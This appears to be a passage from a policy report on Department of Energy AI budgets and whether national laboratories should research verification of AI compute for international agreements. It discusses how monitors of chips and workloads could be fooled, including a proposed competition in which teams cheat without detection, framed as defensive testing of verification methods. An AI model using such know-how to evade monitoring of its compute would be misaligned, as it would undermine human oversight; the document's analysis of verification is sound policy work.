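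Career moves would be a stronger link, because a scientist who changes jobs brings practical knowledge and contacts with former colleagues. People do move within the field. Thiergart, who co-wrote MIRI's 2024 report, was at the Institute for Security and Technology by mid-2025. Kulp, a RAND author in 2025, was listed at the AVID workshop under MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Apart from Foster, these author and speaker lists show no one who came from a national laboratory, but they normally give only a person's current employer, so someone who left Sandia for a start-up would be listed under the start-up.

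Accounts of informal contact are also missing. Cankaya, FAR.AI and Amodo do not describe consulting laboratory staff, although all three were trying to attract people to the field and would have had some reason to mention it. Fellowships and secondments are harder to judge because they would appear in programme rosters and CVs, which this count does not cover.

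## Spending on AI at the laboratories compared with spending on verifying it

For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Department of Energy asked Congress for almost $2 billion for AI. Its nonproliferation requests for 2026 and 2027 include no line for verifying AI compute. Ten people working on verification full time at the laboratories would cost about a quarter of one per cent of the AI request.

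### The department's AI budget

The broadest count of AI and machine learning funding is in the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which covers the whole department. The figures below are in millions of dollars. "Enacted" means Congress provided the money, and "requested" means only that the department asked for it.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
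|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (new) | – | – | 1,200.0 |
| Office of Science | 274.0 | 372.7 | 370.4 |
| NNSA weapons programmes | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| NNSA nonproliferation account | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| NNSA naval reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Rest of the department | 319.4 | 233.6 | 174.0 |
| Total | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

These totals are probably higher than the laboratories' AI spending, because they also cover things like the department's purchases of commercial AI tools. The 2025 total includes $117.5 million for ARPA-E, which funds high-risk energy research. The department had not yet settled ARPA-E's AI figures for 2026 and 2027.

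All the growth in 2027 comes from the new office. Without it, the request would be $769.0 million, 13.5% less than in 2026, and AI money for NNSA's weapons programmes would fall by about a quarter. The White House budget describes the $1.2 billion as support for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, or about $171 million each. The budget would repurpose money from the infrastructure law passed under President Biden. The department describes the office's job more broadly, to include running supercomputers and coordinating with industry.

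The Department of Energy requested $7,138.8 million for the Office of Science, $1,101.2 million less than Congress provided for 2026. Most of the cut would fall on science other than AI. The office's AI funding would fall only slightly, so AI's share of its budget would rise from 4.5% to 5.2%. According to the American Institute of Physics, biological and environmental research would take the deepest cut. Climate and earth modelling would lose 76% of its funding, and what remained would focus on using AI.

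Congress may provide a different amount from the one requested for NNSA. The Congressional Research Service reports that a House committee's version of the annual defence bill would authorise $32.80 billion, in line with the request, but an authorisation permits spending without providing the money.

#### The Genesis Mission and the 2025 budget law

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 (DOE's budget document misprints the year as 2026). The order directs DOE to build a platform that combines federal scientific data, the laboratories' supercomputers and AI models, to speed up research in science, energy and national security.

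The laboratories had started some of this work before the order. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects AI work at the three weapons laboratories with an earlier DOE initiative called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). CSIS gives no amount for FASST, and DOE's table of AI spending has no line for it.

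Genesis has no line in that table either, but DOE has begun awarding money for it. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* reports $320 million in awards to develop the platform. DOE had also recently closed applications for another $294 million for teams working on the mission's scientific challenges, but had not yet named the winners.

Adding this $614 million to the totals in the table would be a mistake because, according to IFP, most of it comes from DOE's regular annual budget, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, or from the laboratories' self-directed research money. IFP also says the president did not directly request money for Genesis in 2027, but the department lists the mission among the purposes of the $1.2 billion. They can both be right if the mission is funded through other programmes' budget lines.

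The 2025 budget law, which its supporters called the One Big Beautiful Bill, gave DOE $150 million in new money through 2026 for the laboratories to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models". The department says it has begun investing in cloud computing and in self-improving models, which learn from the laboratories' discoveries and then help design the next experiments. The law also gave NNSA $115 million to speed up nuclear security work with AI, according to DOE's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. That was about 3% of the $3,885 million in the same list of appropriations, most of which was for weapons and facilities.

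The Department of Energy counts the law's money separately from its annual budget in a summary of the 2027 request. It is unclear whether the table of AI spending also separates the two. If all $265 million came on top of the 2026 total, AI spending that year would be $1,153.9 million.

#### Agreements with AI companies

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. CSIS describes the arrangement but does not give a price. Besides payment, AI companies have a reason to work with the laboratories because they are running short of good training data. The laboratories have decades of archived results and supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions or ageing materials in more detail than anyone else's.

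CSIS is concerned about security. Classified weapons systems run on networks with no outside connection, but much of the AI work takes place on less restricted ones. A foreign hacker trying to steal only a company's model might end up in a computer system close to nuclear research, and the United States could mistake the theft for spying on its weapons. Each new partner also gives hackers another way in.

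Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* is a short appeal for funding to build advanced models from the laboratory's data, including results of past weapons tests, and to buy new supercomputers. Its aims include detecting nuclear, biological and cyber threats and evaluating the safety of AI, but not checking how other countries use AI compute. A funding appeal emphasizes work that the laboratory expects sponsors to fund, so this is better evidence of the laboratory's priorities than of everything its staff do.

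### What the money buys in one programme

Some of the AI money goes to NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, and the programme has since built computer simulations that help the laboratories judge whether warheads still work. The simulations are slow, and the laboratories want to use AI to speed them up. In 2023, staff at the three weapons laboratories and NNSA set out a plan for the following decade in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*.

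The basic tool is a surrogate model, an AI model trained to predict the results of a detailed simulation. Researchers first run the simulation many times with different inputs, then train the model on the results. Ahrens and colleagues write that such models have given answers up to 1,000 times faster with a limited loss of accuracy. This lets a designer try far more versions of a part.

The training is expensive, however. The strategy puts the need at tens of thousands to millions of examples for a typical model. Suppose that a surrogate needs 10,000 examples, that each takes one full simulation, and that a prediction then costs a thousandth as much as a simulation. Measured in full simulations, the cost of examining *N* designs with the surrogate is

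$$10{,}000 + \frac{N}{1{,}000}.$$

Simulating every design directly would take *N* simulations, so the surrogate saves no supercomputer time until a designer has examined about 10,010 designs. For a million designs, the surrogate would take as much computing time as 11,000 simulations, about 91 times less than direct simulation. The laboratories therefore need extra supercomputer time at the start, before AI can reduce the total.

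The laboratories also have too little real data, because there have been few full-scale experiments and there will be no new underground tests. The strategy proposes building known physics into the models so that they cannot, for example, predict a result in which energy appears from nowhere. Researchers would also combine experiments with simulations, and use openly available models where ordinary science resembles weapons science, as it does for many materials.

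The programme would also use AI in the factories. NNSA makes small numbers of unusual parts, and a single faulty one could be disastrous. An AI system could flag defects as a part is made by comparing inspection data with a simulation of how the part should behave. For warheads already in service, the laboratories would build digital twins and compare them with monitoring data. They would also train language models on classified documents to help find the cause of a defect.

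All this needs data storage that connects the laboratories with the production plants, and staff who understand both physics and machine learning. Until the laboratories can establish how far to trust the models, the strategy would limit high-consequence uses to validated solutions or keep a person in the loop. The strategy calls this work "verification" and "validation", which in simulation mean checking that a program solves its equations correctly and that its answers match reality, and are different from checking another country's claims.

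The programme's AI work falls under NNSA's weapons budget, which is why the table above shows much more AI funding there than in nonproliferation. Jason Pruet, who contributed to the strategy, later co-wrote the Los Alamos paper that proposed an "AI Factory" for the weapons laboratories.

### The nonproliferation budget

The budget for nuclear verification is small compared with these sums and has been shrinking. The next table, in millions of dollars, combines figures from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) and its request for 2027.

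| | 2024 enacted | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nonproliferation account | 2,581.0 | 2,396.0 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 |
| DNN R&D | 765.8 | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 |
| NPAC | 212.4 | 227.0 | 212.0 | 214.5 |
| Nuclear Verification (old line, part of NPAC) | 73.6 | 70.8 | 65.2 (requested) | – |
| Monitoring and Verification (new line, part of NPAC) | – | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |

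The large apparent increase in the new Monitoring and Verification line is mostly due to relabeling. For 2025, the only year with enacted figures under both the old and new budget lines, the NPAC total is the same. The new line is $47.4 million larger than the old Nuclear Verification line, and the other lines show that the difference came from nuclear safeguards. Nuclear Verification work made up 60% of the new line that year. If that share has not changed, the work would get about $62 million in 2027, compared with $73.6 million in 2024.

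In its 2026 request, the department asked for 21% more for export controls, or $50.6 million, partly for laboratory equipment and staff to support controls on semiconductors. It proposed cutting verification funding by 8% in the same request and listed verification exercises among the reductions.

A few years earlier, the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022) had proposed "a monitoring and verification initiative" to strengthen NNSA's arms control expertise and develop new technology faster. This may be the Arms Control Advancement Initiative, but the request's overview does not use that name, and two web searches for it found no budget document that did. The overview does not give the initiative's cost separately, only an increase of $106.5 million over 2021 that the initiative would share with other work, such as recovering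 uranium for reactor fuel.

Any boost to NPAC's budget was short-lived. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* gives the budget as $230.7 million in 2023, and Congress provided 8% less in 2024. Progress on equipment has also been slow. In 2022 the department expected to finish a test bay for verification tools at the Pantex weapons plant in 2024. In its budget requests for both 2026 and 2027, the department said it would finish refurbishing a verification test facility there, which may be the same project.

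#### A precedent in biotechnology

NNSA has tried before to apply its nuclear experience to another technology. The 2023 request also proposed a "bioassurance" programme, which would use the laboratories' computing power and experience in export controls, detection and verification to anticipate threats from biotechnology. Congress provided $20 million for the programme in 2023 and nothing in 2024, and the department requested nothing for 2025.

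Bioassurance had its own budget line from the start and cost $20 million, equivalent to 40 staff at $500,000 each. A programme of that size on AI compute would probably have its own budget line too. The bioassurance experience also suggests that NNSA can enter and leave a new field quickly.

#### The search for an AI compute line

As of October 2026, no line for AI compute verification appears in the NPAC chapter of the 2026 request, the programme descriptions and main funding tables of the 2027 nonproliferation request, or the department-wide table of AI spending. The White House budget office's page *Nonproliferation and Arms Control* charts the money NPAC committed from 2023 to 2025, but only for the programme as a whole, so a small project would not show up.

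The $52.4 million requested for AI in the nonproliferation account for 2027 does not fill the gap. It covers AI throughout the account, and the work the department describes under DNN R&D is the search for foreign nuclear activity. Nuclear Threat Science covers the testing of commercial models. Its budget would rise from $148.0 million to $200.1 million, but the request does not list the cost of that testing separately.

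### How large the difference could be

With no published figure for AI compute verification, the best one can do is assume a limit. Suppose that no more than ten laboratory staff work on it full time, and that each costs $500,000 a year including overheads and equipment. Ten is generous compared with the public record, in which only Fujimoto and Benz have clearly written about verifying AI compute, and neither need have done so full time. The assumed spending is $5 million a year. As a share of the 2027 AI request, in millions of dollars, that is

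$$\frac{10 \times 0.5}{1{,}969.0} \approx 0.0025,$$

or about 0.25%. The department would spend $394 on AI for every dollar it spent on verifying AI compute. The table shows how the share changes with the choice of total and with ten times as many staff.

| AI spending used for comparison | Amount ($ million) | 10 staff ($5 million) | 100 staff ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department, 2025 enacted | 769.0 | 0.65% | 6.5% |
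| Whole department, 2026 enacted | 888.9 | 0.56% | 5.6% |
| The same, plus all AI money from the 2025 law | 1,153.9 | 0.43% | 4.3% |
| Whole department, 2027 requested | 1,969.0 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| NNSA only, 2027 requested | 224.7 | 2.2% | 22% |

A verification effort with 100 staff would cost $50 million, less than 7% of the department's AI spending in any of these years. But it would take up nearly half of the Monitoring and Verification line, and the department could hardly describe that line in an open budget without mentioning it. A project with ten staff would cost $5 million, less than 5% of the line, and might well go unmentioned. The budget documents therefore make 100 staff on unclassified NPAC work very unlikely, but they provide little evidence either way about a team of ten.

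#### Limits of the comparison

The share depends heavily on hardware purchases. The new office accounts for 61% of the 2027 request, and the White House describes the office's money as support for supercomputers. That is why the share for ten staff falls from 0.65% in 2025 to 0.25% in 2027, assuming the same ten people in both years. Their annual cost is about 3% of the price of one of the new machines. Even the nonproliferation account includes $25 million in 2027 for a single computer at Oak Ridge, called Dirac, and that amount would pay for the ten staff for five years.

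Verification research is also cheap at the start, when one chip or one power sensor can be enough for an experiment. Ten staff would be a large addition to a field of perhaps 50 people, and the $5 million a year they would cost is substantial next to the field's known grants. A small share of DOE's AI budget could therefore make a big difference. Costs would rise once researchers needed to test on a realistic AI cluster, unless a laboratory lent them time on a machine it had bought for something else.

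These documents may not show classified projects or work that another agency pays a laboratory to do. The AI totals may also omit classified projects, but that matters much less, because a hidden team of ten working on verification would double the assumed effort, while an AI project of the same size would add only 0.25% to the 2027 AI total.

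## The argument that the laboratories should do more

DOE appears to spend very little on verifying AI compute, but that is a fault only if somebody needs the work and the laboratories are suited to it. The case for a larger effort has four premises:

1. Governments may come to want an agreement on AI that they can check.
2. The methods for checking one are not ready and would take years to develop.
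3. The laboratories have skills for this that others lack.
4. They are doing little of this work at present.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes most of this argument and recommends a dedicated verification project at a DOE laboratory.

The first premise says only that governments "may" want an agreement, and the argument needs no more than that. A team of ten would cost about $25 million over five years. If having working methods on the day governments ask for them were worth $1 billion, the team would pay for itself if the chance that its work makes the difference were above

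$$\frac{25}{1{,}000} = 2.5\%.$$

The $1 billion figure is invented, and a sceptic could choose a much lower one. The calculation also assumes that preparing for an agreement does no harm, which opponents of AI arms control might dispute.

### Whether governments will want an agreement

Over 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to pace AI development. According to IFP, the letter depends on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow it down is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first claim but thought the other two rested more on qualitative arguments. It also noted that the letter does not justify any of the three in detail.

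Under IFP's pacing proposal, experts would set risk thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, policy would encourage companies to move chips and staff out of the riskiest work and into serving customers or making AI safer.

An agreement of this kind would be harder to check than a cap on training runs, because AI systems do research partly through inference. One rule that IFP considers would allow reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) only to make a model safer. IFP says compliance with this rule may be impossible to verify even in principle.

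Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing email, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while US law would hold American companies to the terms. They add that slowing everyone else down would help China catch up, because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

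The authors say that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing the counting argument, after a conversation with one of them, but the argument still needs an answer. It is weaker against limits on the amount of compute than against rules on how compute is used, as is the similar doubt raised at Livermore's 2018 workshop. Dodge and Hochberg write that even GPU-hours are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but inspectors can at least count the chips. Hours of use are harder to check, which is a reason to do the research.

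Their alternative, strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and chips already abroad, would need some of the same tools. They give evidence that current enforcement has gaps. In one review of public tenders, Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. To stop this, the United States would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. Verification methods could therefore help a government that never signs an agreement, at least where the companies hosting the chips cooperate.

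The prediction that China would cheat is harder to answer. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it and did not stop the violations. Better detection would not have helped them. Verification is useful only to a government prepared to respond to what it finds, and the laboratories cannot make a government willing to respond.

#### How better monitoring can prevent an agreement

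In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) takes the possibility of an agreement more seriously but finds a different problem, which is that the data used for monitoring could also show how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and which buildings do national security work. Daley imagines that the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and to let the other side monitor it. The monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were.

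A state that fears spying will restrict the data it shares, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access and makes the first state more afraid of spying.

Better analysis can increase the disclosure of secret information because it extracts more from the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor needs 100 readings a day to be confident of catching an undeclared run, and that each reading reveals one unit of secret information. An improved monitor needs only 60 readings, but two units can be inferred from each, so the total disclosed rises from 100 units to 120. A state that could tolerate 110 would accept the first monitor and refuse the improved one. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a better monitor brings an agreement closer.

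Engineers also cannot decide how much proof is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

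Daley still thinks monitoring is worth pursuing if both sides want early warning of the other's actions. That case would not hold if a small lead in AI could become permanent, because the leader would then have no reason to give warning. Where monitoring is worth pursuing, Daley wants designers to have tested what a system reveals beyond the answer to the agreed question, and wants the inspected state to be able to see what data the monitor kept. Specialists in information barriers for warheads have studied a similar problem for years. A laboratory project on AI compute should therefore measure how much a sensor leaks as well as how accurately it classifies workloads.

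### Whether the methods will take years

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that existing tools are enough to begin verification. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, lets one party run agreed code on another's private data and see only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each side kept its data hidden. Harack thinks this would be good enough for commercial models. It might not withstand a determined attack by a great power, because its designers did not plan for such an attacker.

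For state secrets, Harack suggests a second step. The prover's chips would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix the details of a computation without revealing them. Later, the prover would bring the original data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The verifier would confirm that the data match the codes. Agreed tests would run on the data, and only the results would be released. The tests could stay secret too, so the prover could not prepare for them. Harack expects a robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

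The second premise therefore seems right for agreements between rival states, but some agreements between companies could begin sooner. A greater worry is that a few years may be too long. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes of the tamper-resistant processors known as FlexHEGs. On that estimate, a project that began in January 2027 would have them in mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the signatories of the letter want to be able to control the pace of automated research.

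This is an argument against a slow programme, but hardly one for starting later. If the research takes four years and leaders want an agreement two years from now, they would have to wait two years if the research starts today, and four if it starts only when they ask.

IFP expects that, until the methods are ready, governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies and on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The laboratories' experience with inspections might therefore be useful sooner than their other expertise.

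### Who should do the work

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a future in which the US government has taken control of the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The report suggests seven ways to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether government control would be wise. One suggestion is a verification project. Sandia is a possible host because it lists remote sensing and verification among its research priorities. Staff there could study whether energy monitoring would detect unauthorised training, or whether remote sensing could find undeclared data centres. They would work outside the main AGI project and need less strict security clearances.

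IFP's proposal starts with today's private industry. It calls for a consortium led jointly by companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The consortium would fund engineers, arrange access to AI hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

In the most ambitious competition, each team would get a small cluster and run real AI workloads on it. The teams would make mock agreements, such as one that allows running finished models but not training new ones. A team could win a prize by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. The laboratories' studies of workload classification did not include an operator trying to fool the monitor, and this competition would.

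| | Hastings-Woodhouse | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A single government AGI project | The present private industry |
| Lead | One DOE laboratory, possibly Sandia | CAISI and industry together |
| Source of chip expertise | A defence contract with NVIDIA | Companies in the consortium |
| Other research | Cooperation with similar projects abroad | DARPA for prototypes, the National Science Foundation for basic science |
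| Role of DOE's laboratories | Host | None named |

IFP's proposals for verification do not mention DOE. Elsewhere, IFP names the department as one of several that CAISI should work with on AI expertise and evaluation, and discusses DOE's role in building power lines. IFP's recommendation on protecting AI models from theft calls on "relevant" federally funded research and development centers, which is the laboratories' legal category, but the example it gives is RAND.

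IFP doesn't explain the omission, but it says that the government lacks technical expertise in AI verification and would get it by working with companies. This is a serious objection to the third premise. An inspector who has spent a career sealing plutonium containers may know very little about AI chips, and a chip designer could perhaps learn about seals faster than the inspector could learn chip design.

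The laboratories could still fill some gaps in IFP's plan. IFP wants expert attackers to look for ways to evade the monitoring in its pilot data centre, and suggests using the intelligence agencies for this. Sandia's specialists in tamper-revealing seals would also be useful for that work. IFP also calls access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck, and 2% of one of DOE's planned AI supercomputers would be worth about as much as a rack-scale system. Scientists might object to outsiders tampering with a machine they are using, but a laboratory could set aside a rack.

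IFP wants DARPA to follow the precedent of Project Vela, in which the agency, then called ARPA, developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was keeping the 1963 test ban. Los Alamos and Sandia built detectors for the Vela satellites, so the precedent was a partnership with the weapons laboratories and also suggests a role for them in verifying AI compute.

On balance, the laboratories seem better suited as partners than as leaders. A project inside Sandia would need NVIDIA's engineers from the start, as Hastings-Woodhouse recognises, but a consortium could begin without Sandia and bring in its staff later to test the seals and sensors.

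### Whether a rival would trust a weapons laboratory

IFP concedes in a note that American government involvement could make other governments trust the technology less. Involving a weapons laboratory might reduce that trust further. A Chinese official would have good reason to wonder whether a sensor designed at Sandia was collecting more than it reported.

Giving the work to another American institution would not solve the problem, though. DARPA is part of the Pentagon, and a defence contract would tie NVIDIA to the US government as well. If American intelligence agencies tested the pilot data centre for weaknesses, a rival might suspect them of keeping the most useful ones secret.

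Specialists in nuclear verification dealt with distrust partly by testing equipment together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for verifying a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. Each side could see for itself how well the methods worked.

An international Group of Scientific Experts later contributed many of the ideas behind the verification system for a complete test ban. That system now has more than 330 monitoring facilities worldwide. Daley sees the group as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but notes that the work took two decades and relied on existing arms control institutions. The 1988 experiment came 14 years after the treaty it was meant to help verify. AI researchers would have to work much faster, without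 a treaty to build on.

The laboratories could start by publishing a design and letting each side build its own copy. Both copies could then monitor the same test cluster, so that engineers could compare the readings. Harack points out that both sides can inspect every byte of verification software, which is impossible with a human inspector's memory. Hardware is harder to check because a finished chip might not match its published design. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests working with foreign efforts, such as the UK's Safeguarded AI project, from early on. Sandia staff have already proposed hosting technical talks with China. IFP thinks speed probably matters more than international support at this stage.

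The laboratories may also have a conflict of interest. DOE's AI budget is hundreds of times the cost of a small verification team, and the laboratories want to use AI much more. Their managers therefore have a financial reason to prefer the conclusion that limits on AI could not be verified.

Something similar happened in the debate over banning nuclear tests. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley writes that opponents of a ban emphasised assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulties. Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, was one of the ban's best-known opponents. This history is a good reason to follow Daley's advice that tests of monitoring systems should have disclosed funding and that independent researchers should repeat them. It does not justify excluding the laboratories, which also did much of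 the work that made verification possible.

### Whether the present effort is really small

The fourth premise rests on the public record, and the laboratories may be doing more in secret. IFP wants intelligence agencies to use satellite images, intercepted communications and supply-chain records to find out where other countries keep their AI chips and how they use them. The laboratories already do similar work on foreign nuclear programmes, so an agency could have asked for their help without any public record of it.

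A secret programme, even a large one, could help the United States watch China without its cooperation, but it would do much less to prepare an agreement that both countries could check. A state will want to examine any device before letting a rival install it in a data centre, and the small group of engineers outside government can't build on results they aren't allowed to read. The fourth premise is therefore probably true if "this work" means open research on cooperative verification.

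### What the government has asked for

The laboratories normally need a sponsor for work of this kind. Published accounts of the federal government's main decisions on AI up to late November 2026 do not mention any that assigned the laboratories the verification of AI compute.

The decision most relevant to an international agreement is the one to open a dialogue with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it in September 2026, and that the White House said the two sides would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they would share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of the technology. They would also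 set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but none of this requires either country to check the other's data centres.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. Like the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, this would be very difficult to verify because it concerns how commanders make decisions, not what equipment they have. The article mentions no way of checking it.

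There was little sign in Shenzhen of interest in binding limits on AI. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump told the summit the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions on AI chips.

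This is probably the best evidence against the first premise in the near term. IFP nevertheless sees the dialogue as an opportunity, and wants the two countries to start discussing which verification technologies they would use and whether they or a third party would do the auditing. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The main domestic development was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

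The outside auditor would do a form of verification by checking a developer's claims about whether its safeguards work, but the accord doesn't cover how many chips a company has or what they are running. Companies choose their own auditors, because the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. A company could perhaps ask a laboratory for help, but the published descriptions do not mention the laboratories.

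An executive order issued the same day directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. Anyone searching future budget documents for work on AI compute will have to use both terms.

#### Bills before Congress

IFP describes several bills that deal with information about AI or control of the hardware:

- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the risks of their internal use of AI to the Commerce Department.
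- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on models that companies use only internally, including some that can speed up AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers.
- The Chip Security Act would require AI chips to have a way of verifying their location without giving away private information.

The last of these is the closest to AI compute verification. It is meant to stop smuggling, but a verifier could use the same feature to look for chips missing from a declared site. IFP's account of these bills mentions no task for DOE's laboratories.

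The bill most likely to do so is the one by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would give DOE a programme for evaluating advanced AI. Evaluating a model is different from checking compute, as NNSA's work with Anthropic shows. Still, if the programme required developers to provide information, DOE could later ask them about their chips. It is unclear whether the bill's text allows this or gives the laboratories any part in verification, so the finding about the other bills does not extend to this one.

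### How much more the laboratories should do

Even if all four premises are true, the laboratories could be right not to work on verifying AI compute if that work would displace something more important. Funding for nuclear verification has been falling, and some of the people best suited to verifying AI compute are presumably the people the government would need to monitor Iran. It would be hard to justify moving them to a problem that no sponsor has asked them to solve. The argument for doing more is much stronger if the work has new funding or is a small project that a laboratory pays for itself.

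Such a project could begin before Congress acts or a summit is held. Ten people could try to defeat a power sensor on a rack of AI chips, measure what else could be learned from its readings, and publish the design for others to attack. The results could help enforce export controls even if no agreement is ever reached, and anyone negotiating an agreement would know which proposed methods had survived a serious attempt to cheat.
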